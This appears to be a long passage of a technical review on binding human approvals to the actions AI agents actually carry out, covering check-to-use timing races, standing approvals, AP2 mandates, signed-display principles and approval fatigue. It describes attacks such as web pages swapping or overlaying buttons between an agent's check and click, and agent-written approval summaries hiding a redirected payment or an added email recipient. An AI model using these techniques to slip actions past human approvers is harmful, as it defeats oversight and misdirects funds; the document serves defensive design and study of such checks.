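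In two of the five systems, the rule's verdict on a proposed action changed in nearly half of all cases after a single step (including cases where the action became acceptable). Longer delays made little difference, so reducing the delay from eight steps to one would have achieved little there. In a third system, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a shorter delay would have helped. Shraga and colleagues did not test delays of less than one step.

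Their own remedy leaves the delay unchanged and estimates how long each approval will last by dividing the value's distance from the limit by its recent rate of change. If a ticket costs $500, the limit is $600 and the price has been changing by about $10 a minute, the approval is estimated to last ten minutes. If the action would run later than that, the system does something safer instead. This reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%.

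The method works only for facts that change gradually. A supplier's bank account number changes all at once, and so does the price of DynWeb's ticket, which stays at $500 and then jumps to $700. With no recent change in the price, the estimate would keep the approval valid for as long as the system allows, and the agent would buy the ticket.

### Aiming at what is left

A late check works much less well against someone who can choose when to make the change. Zheng and colleagues tested both random and deliberately timed changes with the same separate check, which reads the record, evaluates it and then writes. When other programs changed the records at random times, up to 66.0% of attempts ended in an unsafe write without the check, and at most 0.2% did with it.

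In the other experiment, a change came exactly between the check and the write. The share of unsafe writes was 45.5%, the same as with no check. Five of the 11 scripted situations contained a harmful change, also 45.5%, so every harmful change got through. A conditional write allowed no unsafe writes in either experiment and was faster, with a median time of 0.19 milliseconds compared with 0.30 for the separate check. There is therefore no reason to use a late check if a service offers an atomic step.

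On a web page, the attacker also has to hit the right moment. Jiang and colleagues estimate the chance with a simple model. Suppose the agent's planning time is equally likely to be anything between a and b seconds, and a gap of w seconds remains after the check. An attacker who picks one moment for the change succeeds with a probability of at most

w / (b − a).

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds and a gap of 0.13 seconds, the attacker's maximum success rate under the model is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In 1,000 real trials, an attacker who always made the change after 13 seconds succeeded twice, and one who picked a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded three times. Those rates are about a tenth of the maximum. The researchers point out that real planning times don't stay within fixed limits.

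Even so, 0.2% may be too high for payments. If a thousand agents visited a hostile page, about two attacks would be expected to succeed. The attackers in these trials also timed their attacks by elapsed time alone. Jiang and colleagues argue that an outsider can't see when the agent will finish planning, and so can't time an attack reliably. But in another paper titled *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds in Android agents and found them stable enough for an attacker to measure in advance. The attacker would still have to predict a ten-second delay to within 0.13 seconds, which is much harder than predicting it roughly.

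A page may not need to predict anything, though, because its scripts can react when the pointer moves over a button or starts to press it. If the agent moves a pointer in order to click, that signal comes after the last check, and the page could put something else under the pointer before the click is complete. Attackers on the file race succeeded in a similar way once their mazes let them see how far the program had got. None of the trials included a page that reacted to the pointer, so the 0.2% figure covers only attackers who can't see what the agent is doing.

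There is little other evidence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only TOCTOU-Bench and DynWeb under this kind of failure. The closest later test is Xu's April paper, which studies agents that operate a whole desktop through screenshots and clicks. Its attacker can run an ordinary program on the same computer. Over ten tasks, the gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds.

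Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before the click. It compares both the area around the target and the rest of the screen with the earlier screenshot, and it looks for new windows with suspicious titles. The check takes less than 0.1 seconds. In 180 trials, the attacker either put a new window on the screen or brought a hidden one to the front, and the defence stopped the agent every time. Half of those trials are weak evidence, because they used a small banner or a dialog box that never redirected the click even without the defence.

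The defence raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary runs, but the screen barely changed in those runs. The defence stops the agent whenever more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area change. The attacker's small banner changed 1.1% of them, so a genuine notification of the same size would probably have stopped the agent too.

Xu then placed a transparent layer over the "Place Order" button on a web page. The two screenshots looked the same, and the click sent the order to the attacker in 44 of 45 trials. The defence stopped the remaining trial only because an unrelated animation had altered the screen. Xu suggests also checking the page's structure, but did not test this. Such a check could detect a new layer but still miss a change to the code behind a button if the button's name, text and position stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues do not record changes to that code.

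Jiang and colleagues also discuss checking after the click, when a model would look at the resulting page and judge whether the outcome fits what the agent intended. This could stop an error from spreading to later steps, but it comes too late to prevent a mistaken bank transfer. It also requires another model call for each action, and the judgement can vary from one run to the next.

Jiang and colleagues would prefer browsers to provide the missing atomic step. A browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the button. Or the agent could send its click with a condition, such as the button's identity and a digest of the text around it, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. Either would close the gap inside the page. But the page is only a copy of what the bank's server holds, and it can be out of date. In DynWeb's ticket case, the purchase page that opens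 after the click doesn't display the new price. If somebody changes the supplier's account on the server while the page still shows the old one, neither method will detect the change, and the money will go to the new account unless the click also submits the account number and the bank checks it.

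## Approving a class of actions, and what exact approval costs

So far, the manager has approved invoice 4711 as a single payment with every field fixed. A company that receives 2,000 invoices a month would need 2,000 separate approvals. Most companies give their own staff broader permission. A clerk may pay any invoice up to a set amount if it comes from a known supplier and matches a purchase order, and a manager reviews only the rest. A standing approval gives an agent the same kind of permission.

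For some tasks, exact approval isn't possible. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes a payment standard begun by Google, gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The user can only approve a description, because there are no particular seats to approve when they give this instruction. If the agent finds seats and then waits for the user to approve them, somebody else may buy them first.

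Exact approval has drawbacks even where it is possible. Every request interrupts somebody and delays the work until they answer, and a person who gets too many requests may stop reading them. The system may also refuse a payment because of a change that the approver wouldn't care about, such as a new phone number in the supplier's record. And a manager may decide better about a rule than about each case. Spending three seconds on each of 1,200 small invoices takes an hour, which the manager could spend on a single rule for them instead.

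A forged invoice for 8,400 euros will still go through if it meets the rule, so the protection depends heavily on what the rule covers.

### What "always allow" records

Many coding agents offer an "always allow" button when they ask to run a command. A user who presses it for a command that deletes one temporary folder may not know whether the product has recorded approval for that exact command, for the deletion program with any folder, or for the deletion program on any of the user's machines.

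Several of the OpenClaw advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected came from reusable approvals that left out a field, such as the arguments or the folder. The repairs kept approvals reusable but added the missing field, so an approval still worked for the same command in the same place and no longer worked elsewhere.

A rule may leave a field open, but someone should have chosen to do so. Santos-Grueiro accepts an "always allow" rule only if its recorded scope covers the full input of the operation. For the deletion command, the record has to specify the program, arguments, folder and machine, even if the value for one of them is "any".

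### Structured permissions in OAuth

OAuth is the usual way to let a program act on an account held with another company, for example to let accounting software read bank transactions. The program requests permission, the person agrees on a page run by the account's provider, and the program receives an access token. Traditionally the request contains *scopes*, short labels such as "payments". Such a label can't specify an amount or a payee, so the token may allow any payment from the account.

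RFC 9396, a standard from 2023, lets the program send a structured description instead. The description is a list of JSON objects, each with a type and the fields that belong to that type. A request for a standing approval to pay suppliers might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "max_amount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "10000.00"},
  "suppliers": ["S-118", "S-204"]
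}
```

RFC 9396 defines "type" and a few common fields such as "actions". The payment service defines the other fields and their meanings. The same format can hold one amount, one account and one invoice number, which would make the approval exact. The standard therefore lets companies write an approval as broad or narrow as they like, but doesn't specify how broad it should be. The payment service still has to enforce the limits each time the agent uses the token. If the company wants a monthly limit as well as a limit per payment, the service also has to keep a running total of the month's payments.

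### One cart or a described purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a purchase approval as a signed *mandate*. Google published the current version, 0.2, when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop the protocol, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

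A *checkout mandate* shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate* shows the payment companies what it may spend. Either can be *closed*, covering one finished cart, or *open*, setting conditions for a cart the agent has not yet found. Descriptions of version 0.1 used the names cart mandate, intent mandate and payment mandate, according to the documentation of FARIGATE, a program that checks mandates.

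If the user is present, AP2 uses ordinary payload binding. The merchant signs the cart, the user sees it on a screen that no language model controls, and the user's signature covers a digest of it. If the user is absent, the user signs open mandates beforehand that contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs closed mandates with its own key and sends both sets. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* always requires a closed mandate, so the merchant never has to act on a description alone.

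| | One cart | A described purchase |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The merchant's signed cart, with its items and total | Conditions, such as acceptable items, merchants and amounts |
| Who signs for the final cart | Normally the user | The agent, with the key named in the open mandate |
| What the merchant checks | The digest of the cart | The digest of the cart and every condition on the checkout |
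| If the price rises first | The user has to approve a new cart | The purchase can go ahead within the approved amount |

The conditions can be quite exact. One example in the documentation requires one pair of shoes, in either of two styles, and one particular pair of socks. A cart with both styles of shoe fails, and so does a cart without the socks. But version 0.2 defines only two conditions for a checkout, a list of merchants and a list of items, and neither has an obvious way to express "close to the main stage". Developers can define new conditions, and a merchant that can't tell whether a cart meets the conditions can return an error that brings the user back to approve it.

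An open mandate also has to last until the agent finds something to buy. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish, and the sample open mandate in its documentation lasts one hour. An agent waiting for a pair of shoes to fall below $100 might need weeks, and the mandate could authorise a purchase throughout that time.

Repeated use is harder to control because two different carts can satisfy the same description. The specification forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But the specification also treats the agent as a possible attacker, so someone else has to notice a second purchase. If the mandate lists two merchants, neither can see what the other has sold.

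The same problem arises with totals. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes conditions for repeated payments and an overall budget, but no single merchant can tell how much of the budget is left. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, wrote in 2026 that recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a record that several companies can consult. Its draft framework for such a record was open for comment until 30 September.

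Limits can also add up to more than the approver expects. In Dakota's payment interface, each payee has a separate budget unless the rule sets an overall ceiling. A rule that gives four suppliers 10,000 euros each allows 40,000 euros in total, and adding a fifth supplier raises the total to 50,000 although nobody has changed an amount. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee to a rule that has no overall ceiling.

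### Reusing an earlier decision

Companies can also reduce the number of requests by reusing a decision that somebody has already made about the same thing. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design for this. It stores every decision in a *ledger*, a record that software can extend but not rewrite. A small program called the adapter holds the credential for the final action, such as merging code or publishing an article, and acts only if four conditions hold:

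1. The steps that the workflow actually took must include an approval of the kind required on that path. If some invoices go through the legal department and others through purchasing, an approval from one doesn't count on the other's path.
2. The decision must come from the same policy version and the same state of the ledger that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The digest of the item must match the digest in the decision. If the reviewer edited the item, the record holds digests of the old version, the edit and the new version, and the adapter may release only the new version.
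4. If the decision comes from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, it must pass further tests.

The second condition makes the decision easy to reconstruct afterwards, but it can leave the adapter applying an outdated policy. If the transaction for invoice 4711 begins on Monday and the company tightens its payment policy on Tuesday, the adapter still applies Monday's policy on Thursday. The conditions also don't cover a manager who changes their mind after approving. Commit-time authorisation would catch that withdrawal.

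The software may reuse an earlier decision only if the policy version and the situation are the same and the earlier reviewer's credentials still meet the requirement. To compare two situations, it reduces each to a canonical form and requires an exact match. For a code change, the form includes the repository, the policy version, the change itself and a digest of the test results that the reviewer was supposed to read. If any of these conditions isn't met, the request goes to a person.

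When the test succeeds, the system writes a new record instead of pointing the adapter to the old one, because the old record covers an old action. The new record contains the digest of the current item and its evidence, the current policy version, the earlier decision's position in the ledger, and the result of the credential check. The adapter can then check it as if a person had just decided. Each new record must also trace directly to a human decision or a declared rule, not to another reused record. If the original decision turns out to be wrong, an auditor can then find every action that relied on it.

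Payments show why the choice of fields in the canonical form matters. Suppose the form contains the supplier, the account and the amount. A second invoice for 8,400 euros from the same supplier would match, and the system would reuse the manager's approval. But a second identical invoice is often a duplicate, which the manager should catch. Adding the invoice number prevents this, but then no two genuine invoices match, so the manager has to approve each one.

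### Replaying 271,035 traces

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the savings from public records of past work. They used 33,056 code changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub, 236,532 machine translations that people had revised for Wikipedia, and 1,447 traces from a writing assistant. They went through each set in order, let the software reuse only earlier decisions, and compared the result with what the person had done. Then they added an automatic rule for code and another for translations.

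| Workload | Avoided by reuse | Disagreement | Avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The disagreement columns show disagreements as a share of all decisions, including those that still went to a person. With rules switched on, people had decided differently in about 1% of the avoided reviews for code, 42% for translations and 38% for writing suggestions.

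For code, exact matching was fairly safe, but it would have saved only about 300 of 33,056 reviews. This is good evidence for standing approvals, because code changes rarely repeat exactly, and a company that reuses approvals only for exact matches will keep asking its reviewers about nearly everything.

For writing suggestions, matches were common but often wrong. The canonical form included the preceding text and the prompt template, but apparently not the suggestion itself, so two cases may have matched because the writers had reached the same point, even though the assistant offered them different sentences. An approval that requires an exact match on too few fields covers a class of actions.

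The automatic rules had very different results. The rule for code skipped review when a change affected only documentation, and people had rarely objected to such changes. The rule for translations skipped review for short passages from low-risk sources that had passed checks on terminology and structure. It avoided another 8.21% of reviews but added disagreement in 5.20% of all cases, so people had changed the text in about 63% of the cases it let through. The ledger made it possible to trace the extra disagreement to this rule.

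Bindschaedler and colleagues then ran a keyword search for likely causes of the 25,004 disagreements among avoided translation reviews. It flagged 3,444 as possible cases of clumsy wording, misordered phrases or poorly chosen terms, none of which the rule's checks would detect. The other 86.2% remain unclassified, and nobody verified the labels by hand.

A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since a translator may polish a sentence that was good enough, and a reviewer may approve a bad change. The study also relies entirely on traces reconstructed from existing records. Nobody ran the design in a live workflow or compared it with an approval system already in use. The records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the credential part of the reuse test had no real data. The savings are therefore what reuse might achieve if every credential passed.

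### What exact checks cost

Santos-Grueiro measured the delay from exact approval more directly, in a system with reservations between two services. His checker took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on the initial check than a simpler program that received the same evidence and applied the same policy. That difference doesn't measure the delay of checking compared with not checking. The complete path took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The reservation probably adds more delay than the checker, since issuing one took 26 to 30 milliseconds in a single desktop run. Even the whole path is short compared with the seconds a web agent spends reasoning before each step, or the wait for a person who answers the next morning.

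Losses were much larger when several programs tried to change the same record. In one test, 16 workers each obtained a reservation for the same record at the same version and then tried to write. The first write raised the version number, which made the other 15 reservations useless, so only 6.25% of the attempts succeeded. With four workers, 25% succeeded. When each worker had its own record and ten seconds to finish, every write succeeded.

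A longer reservation doesn't help the losers, because the version they refer to no longer exists and they have to start again. If all the remaining workers retry together after each success, 16 changes take 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 attempts, of which 120 fail. That may be acceptable for software that retries in a fraction of a second, but not when every new attempt needs the manager's approval.

Writes also failed when their reservations expired too soon. With 16 workers in one program, each writing to a separate record, almost no writes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, while nearly 99% finished within one second. The delay came mainly from the workers' program, which typically took 342 milliseconds between receiving a reservation and using it. When each worker ran as a separate process on cloud machines, about 96% of the writes finished within 100 milliseconds and at least 99.69%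 within 300. So a company can often keep reservations short by fixing the program that uses them. Extending the reservation is easier, but it also lets a withdrawn approval keep working for longer.

Harmless changes also caused refusals. In tests with LangChain, Santos-Grueiro tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so changing a field that the agent hadn't read raised the version and invalidated the approval. This led to four refusals for one model and three for each of the other four, 16 in all.

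The agents caused the same problem themselves when they grouped two approved changes to one ticket, because the first change invalidated the approval for the second. After the second change was refused, three of the five models went back to the reviewer and obtained a fresh approval. One reread the ticket and stopped, and another kept grouping its changes and never completed the second.

These refusals are weaker evidence against exact approval than they seem, because the policy had made the entire ticket a premise. A narrower premise would have let the harmless edits pass. It would also help some of the 16 competing workers, but only those that change different fields. If all 16 try to set the same field, refusing 15 keeps them from overwriting one another. As for the two grouped changes, the reviewer could have approved them together, as one action with one version check.

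### A class for the manager, an exact permission for the bank

In reply to the case for standing approvals, Santos-Grueiro argues that a manager can approve a class of actions while software issues a separate permission for each exact action in it, so a company doesn't have to choose between one broad approval and thousands of separate ones. AP2 takes this approach when it turns an open mandate into a closed one, and Guarded Commits does something similar when reuse writes a new record.

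Suppose the manager approves all payments of up to 10,000 euros to listed suppliers, as long as the invoice matches a purchase order and the month's total stays below 50,000 euros. On Thursday the agent asks to pay invoice 4711. The approval service confirms that the request meets the rule and issues a single-use reservation for a payment of 8,400 euros to one account. The bank's gate checks the payment against that reservation, so the payment fails if a connector changes the account on the way. If the manager had withdrawn the rule on Wednesday, the approval service would not have issued the reservation.

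This keeps most of the protection against binding mismatches and late changes without asking the manager about each invoice, and it adds little delay (see the measurements above). It doesn't prevent bad choices within the class. If a fraudster gets a false invoice matched to a purchase order, or the agent pays a real invoice that the company disputes, the approval service will issue a permission that exactly matches the wrong payment. The monthly ceiling limits the damage to 50,000 euros, but only if the approval service counts payments that are still under way. Otherwise, two payments that start at the same time could each fit under the ceiling but together exceed it.

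### How narrow an approval should be

Some rough accounting shows what the answer depends on. Let h be the cost of one review, and d the average cost per action of waiting and of wrongful refusals. Let p be the share of actions within the class that shouldn't run, q the share of those that a reviewer would stop, and L the average loss when one goes through. Approving each action separately is worthwhile if

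q × p × L > h + d.

Suppose each review costs 10 euros, including delays, and reviewers stop half of the bad payments. For payments of 8,400 euros, separate approval is worthwhile if more than about one in 420 is bad. For payments of 40 euros, more than half would have to be bad. A spending limit is a crude way to act on this difference, but it makes sense even if nobody can state p precisely. Counting bad actions isn't enough, because the benefit of review also depends on q. If reviewers approve everything without reading it, q is close to zero, and separate approvals cost money but prevent almost no losses.

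The replayed traces give a rough estimate of q × p because they show how often reviewers intervened. If every intervention was justified, q × p is about 1% for the avoided code reviews and about 63% for the cases covered by the translation rule. The traces give no values for L. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a wrong decision about a published translation matters more than one about a writing suggestion, which is easy to reverse, but they leave severity-weighted losses to later work. Santos-Grueiro measured the parts of d that come from machine time and refused writes, but not how long people take to answer.

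A company could find the missing values by randomly assigning similar invoices to separate approval or to a rule. It would plant some known bad invoices to see how many the reviewers stop, and have other people examine a sample from both groups later, without time pressure. It should also vary the number of requests per reviewer, since q may fall as requests increase. Real losses alone would be too rare to estimate the values quickly. If one invoice in 10,000 is a costly fraud, a company with 2,000 invoices a month will see two or three a year.

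## Whether the approver saw what was bound

A reviewer can stop a bad payment only if the approval screen shows what is wrong with it. Suppose the agent writes the text on a manager's approval screen. The screen lists the supplier's real account, but the request contains a different one. The manager approves, and the approval service signs the digest of the request. When the payment runs, the request's digest matches the signed one, so the money goes to the wrong account.

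Some argue that a correct digest establishes what the manager approved, because nobody can change the request afterwards and anyone can verify the signature. They treat a misleading screen as a separate fault to fix. Others argue that the digest establishes only which bytes the approval covers. In their view, the manager never agreed to this payment, because people approve what a screen shows them.

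*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) separates the two claims using Tamarin, a program that proves or refutes statements about security protocols. In the paper's design, the approver's phone signs a digest of the request. Tamarin proves that a valid signature means the phone signed exactly that request, even if the page on the phone displayed a different one. Proving that the person approved the request also requires assuming that the page displays the request truthfully and that the person decides from the request's own fields, not from the agent's explanation. If either assumption fails, Tamarin finds a case in which the signature is valid but the person agreed to something else.

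Both sides can accept that result. They differ over whether a company may take the two assumptions for granted.

### What you see is what you sign

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998 while working on legally binding digital signatures. Cryptomathic, the company Landrock founded, explains in *What is WYSIWYS?* that the principle means that what the signer reads on the screen is authentic and that the signer can sign only a document nobody has tampered with.

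Taken literally, the phrase describes something impossible. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call it "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of their possible representations. Some program always translates the bits into text, so the principle has to be about that program. Write x for the bytes that the digest covers and R(x) for the text that the program produces from them. The principle then requires three things:

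1. A trusted display. The agent must not be able to alter the screen that displays R(x) or to press the button itself.
2. A rendering derived from the bound bytes. The screen must display R(x), computed from the same x as the digest, and keep any text the agent wrote about x clearly apart.
3. No hidden field that changes the effect. If x and x′ have different effects, R(x) and R(x′) must differ too.

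An approval screen that shows only the supplier, the amount and the invoice number fails the third requirement, because payments to two different accounts look the same on it. The two security advisories about arguments missing from the screen describe the same fault. Even a screen that shows the whole request can miss effects that depend on the surroundings, such as those of the database trigger. For this reason, *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* argues for asking people to approve effects.

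The first requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature is only as secure as the computer that runs the signing program, and a compromised computer can make somebody wrongly liable for a document. Moving the approval to a phone doesn't guarantee a trusted display either. A phone can sign with a *passkey*, a private key stored on the device, but Kodathala and colleagues note that the passkey software signs the data without displaying them, so the person sees whatever the web page displays.

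### Valid signatures at Bybit

A false display led to the theft of more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025, although no AI agent was involved. Bybit was trying to move funds from an offline wallet to one connected to the internet, which Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes as a routine transfer that needed signatures from several employees. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that attackers altered what the signers saw, and the signers unknowingly authorised a different transaction.

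Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said every signer saw an interface with the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. Check Point Research stresses that the attackers didn't exploit a flaw in the smart contract, the program on the blockchain that controlled the wallet.

Payload binding would not have helped, because the transaction that ran was the one the employees had signed. Requiring at least three signatures protects a company against one careless or dishonest signer, but it didn't help here because the same altered interface misled all the signers. Limiting each approval to one exact action is usually a safeguard, but it didn't prevent this loss because one action was enough to empty the wallet.

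### Typed data and readable descriptions

Bybit's wallet was on Ethereum, a blockchain whose developers had been working on readable approvals for years. They call signing without a readable version of the data *blind signing*. Snake Charmers' *web3.py Patterns*, a programming guide, warns that nobody can tell at a glance whether a digest belongs to a harmless message or to one that lets an attacker take their money.

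Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, define a way to sign data together with their structure, so that a wallet can display named fields where it used to display a string of meaningless characters. The payment of invoice 4711 might have this structure:

```
Payment(string invoice,string supplier,string account,uint256 amount)
```

The wallet then signs a digest of three parts joined end to end:

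```
0x1901  ‖  domain separator  ‖  H( H(structure) ‖ encoded values )
```

The opening bytes mark the data as a structured message, so nobody can pass the signature off as one for a transaction. The *domain separator* identifies the application, which makes a signature given to one application invalid in another. Because the digest also covers the structure, renaming "amount" to "fee" would invalidate the signature. The wallet can therefore display field names and values that the signature covers.

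The standard doesn't prevent anyone from reusing a signature, so the application still needs something like a nonce. It also doesn't make the values easy to understand. It has no decimal fractions, so the message would have to give the amount in cents, and a wallet that relies only on the message's structure would display 840000. A manager might read that as 840,000 euros.

*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), still a draft, proposes a remedy. An application's developers write a *descriptor*, a file that lists the smart contracts it applies to and explains how to display each field. It can also contain a sentence template such as "Send {value} to {to}". The wallet checks that the descriptor applies to the transaction's contract, fills in the values from the transaction and displays the result. Ledger's signing devices display this description on their own screens, so a signer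 can compare it with the one on the website, as Bybit's signers would have needed to do.

But a readable description means trusting more people. Castillo and colleagues warn that a descriptor can make a dangerous transaction look harmless, and they leave it to others to run a registry of descriptors. Wallets also rely on outside sources for names, so if a wallet shows "Müller GmbH" instead of an account number, whoever supplied the name can mislead the signer. The draft therefore recommends displaying the full address as well. Showing the account number avoids relying on those sources, but few people can tell whether the number is the right one.

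Coverage is another limit. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* describes how hard it is to extend the format to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets. When one contract calls another that has no descriptor, the draft lets the wallet display a digest of the inner call, so the signer is back to signing blind. In *EIP-7730*, a forum discussion of the proposal, one participant argued that a wallet should refuse to display a description that no longer has a valid endorsement. Another wanted a separate warning for descriptions withdrawn as malicious, since a missing description may only mean that nobody has written one.

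Ledger also explains that the description never modifies the transaction. The signature is therefore the same whichever description appeared, so it can't later prove what the signer read. A company that builds its own approval service can fix this by adding a second digest, computed from the displayed text, to the signed record.

### Consent Integrity

A payment has a few fields with fixed meanings. The commands that coding agents run are much harder to render, because a short command can start a long script or contain text that only becomes readable after decoding. In many coding agents, the agent also writes the summary that the user approves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a property called *Consent Integrity* for this case, with four conditions:

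- A trusted program outside the agent, the *mediator*, computes the text on the screen from the real action.
- The text includes every fact that matters for security.
- The agent can't draw on the screen or answer the prompt.
- No other action can run under the approval.

The mediator intercepts the command before it runs. It strips out padding, decodes hidden text and checks for actions such as contacting an outside server, using passwords or keys, deleting data permanently, and making changes outside the project's folder. If the command runs a local script, the mediator reads the script too. It also tracks which files came from the internet. It displays what it found and labels the agent's own summary as untrusted. In Weng's example, the agent describes a command as "Apply the recommended editor settings", while the mediator shows that the command will download and run code.

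The mediator also applies payload binding, using a digest of the intercepted command, so the approval works for no other command.

No such analysis can understand every program, so Weng weakens the second condition. The mediator must report every relevant fact that it can reliably extract. If it can't classify an action, it must mark the action as *uninspectable* and ask the user about it. The aim is never to present a dangerous action as safe. The user may have to decide about an action that nobody can explain, but will be told that this is the case.

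Weng tested the prototype on two public collections written by other people. One lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and the other gives examples of their normal use.

| Commands | Specific danger named | Marked uninspectable | Passed without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,330 misuses | 30.5% | 59.5% | 10.0% |
| 28,798 normal examples | 8.9% | 87.0% | 4.1% |

All the misuses that passed without a prompt ran through programs on the mediator's list of trusted tools. A shorter list would let fewer misuses through but cause even more prompts. Weng presents this trade-off as the main finding and doubts that a program that only inspects commands from outside can avoid it.

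The table also suggests that a prompt alone is almost no help in spotting misuse. The mediator showed a prompt for 90.0% of the misuses and 95.9% of the normal examples, so a command that triggers a prompt is no more suspicious than one that doesn't. A named danger is more informative, since it appeared more than three times as often among the misuses. Prompts would probably be less frequent in daily work than in the test, because the collection includes separate examples for rare tools and most people use a few common ones.

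In a smaller test, the mediator explained 17 of 22 deceptive requests and marked the other five as uninspectable. It also refused all three attempts to run a different action after approval. Weng wrote both the test cases and the program, and reports that an earlier version also had a perfect score on its own cases but missed common misuses. The 10.0% is therefore the better guide. The prototype doesn't intercept commands on a real system or provide a protected screen. Weng assumes both, and without them the agent could run a command that bypasses the mediator.

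### Comparing displays

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether a truthful screen leads to better decisions, which Weng didn't, but they used language models as approvers. Some agents already send their approval requests to a model, so the results matter even if they don't apply to people. The researchers gave 15 models 23 requests that departed from the user's task and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly unusual. The models saw either the agent's description or a card that trusted code had computed from the request.

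| Display | Altered requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| Card computed from the request | 98% | 16% |

In one case, a user wanted to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to somebody else. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all refused it when they read the card. Reading the descriptions more carefully could not have caught every altered request, because some had exactly the same description as a harmless one.

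The test's design caused most of the wrongful refusals. The card displayed the text of each message, which was often a placeholder such as "<report placeholder>", and the models refused those messages. Without those refusals, the rate of wrongful refusals would have been about 2%.

The card worked less well when the agent had replaced a value with another plausible one, and the models refused 88% of those requests. A manager who sees a substituted account number on the screen has the same difficulty, because nothing about the number looks wrong. A card that showed the account on record next to the one in the request would make the change visible.

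Leaving fields off the card also let more attacks through in a simulation. A screen showing only the payee and the amount, the two facts that European payment rules cover, let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. The simulated approver's error rates were assumptions, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

When the models had the card, removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. A simulated approver who believed the explanation did no better with the card than without it. People may fall anywhere between the models and the simulated approver.

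*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) did test displays on people. It concerns actions that are harmless alone but, combined with earlier steps, do something the user has forbidden. Its display organises the evidence around the consequence of the next action. Participants approved fewer unsafe actions with this display than with a log of the same evidence, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

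### A 93% approval rate

Even a perfect card doesn't help an approver who doesn't read it. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to the software blog tianpan.co (2026). Anthropic linked the figure to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The blog compares this to how people dismiss cookie banners and browser warnings.

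The figure fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Suppose two in every 100 requests are bad. A careful user who refuses both, plus five others for ordinary reasons, approves 93%. A user who refuses seven at random also approves 93% but stops, on average, only 7% of the bad requests. In the earlier estimate for 8,400-euro payments, where reviewers stopped half of the bad ones, review was worth its cost if more than one payment in 420 was bad. If reviewers stop only 7%, more than one in 59 has to be bad.

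An average also can't show *habituation*, the gradual loss of attention as prompts repeat. To measure that, a developer would have to follow the same users over time and record both how many requests they approve and how many bad ones they let through.

### A trial with altered requests

One trial could answer both questions. A company would secretly alter a few of the ordinary requests its staff are asked to approve, with safeguards to keep the altered ones from running. It would randomly assign each person one of three displays: the agent's summary, a card computed from the request, or the same card with every difference from the company's records marked. It would count how many altered and unaltered requests each group refused, and measure how long people took.

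The altered requests would have to be rare, because people who expect a trick in every fifth request read more carefully than they do at work. The trial would also have to run for weeks to detect any loss of attention. Researchers would need about 90 altered requests per display to distinguish a display with which people catch 50% of them from one with which they catch 70%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If one request in 50 is altered, that means about 4,500 decisions per display, and more if each person makes many of them.

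If people with the card still refused nearly all the altered requests after several weeks, a company could treat a signed digest as good evidence of what its manager meant to approve. If people missed half of the altered requests whichever display they used, the digest would still prevent later changes to the request, but the company should have software compare the account with its records before asking the manager.

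## Whether the agent can be relied on to notice a change

Even a careful manager reading the approval screen on Monday can't see what will change on Tuesday. The agent is still working on Thursday and could look again. If a capable model rereads the approval and the supplier's record before it pays, and stops when either has changed, the payment service may not need to check anything.

Relying on the agent to notice changes would suit a company whose bank can't read its approvals. An attentive agent might also catch changes that no policy lists. If the supplier's latest email says that a liquidator has taken over the business, the agent could hold the payment and ask the manager, whereas a version check would pass because nobody has edited the supplier's record. The opposing view is that rereading is only a habit, which varies between models and tasks, and that some changes come too late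 for any reader to catch.

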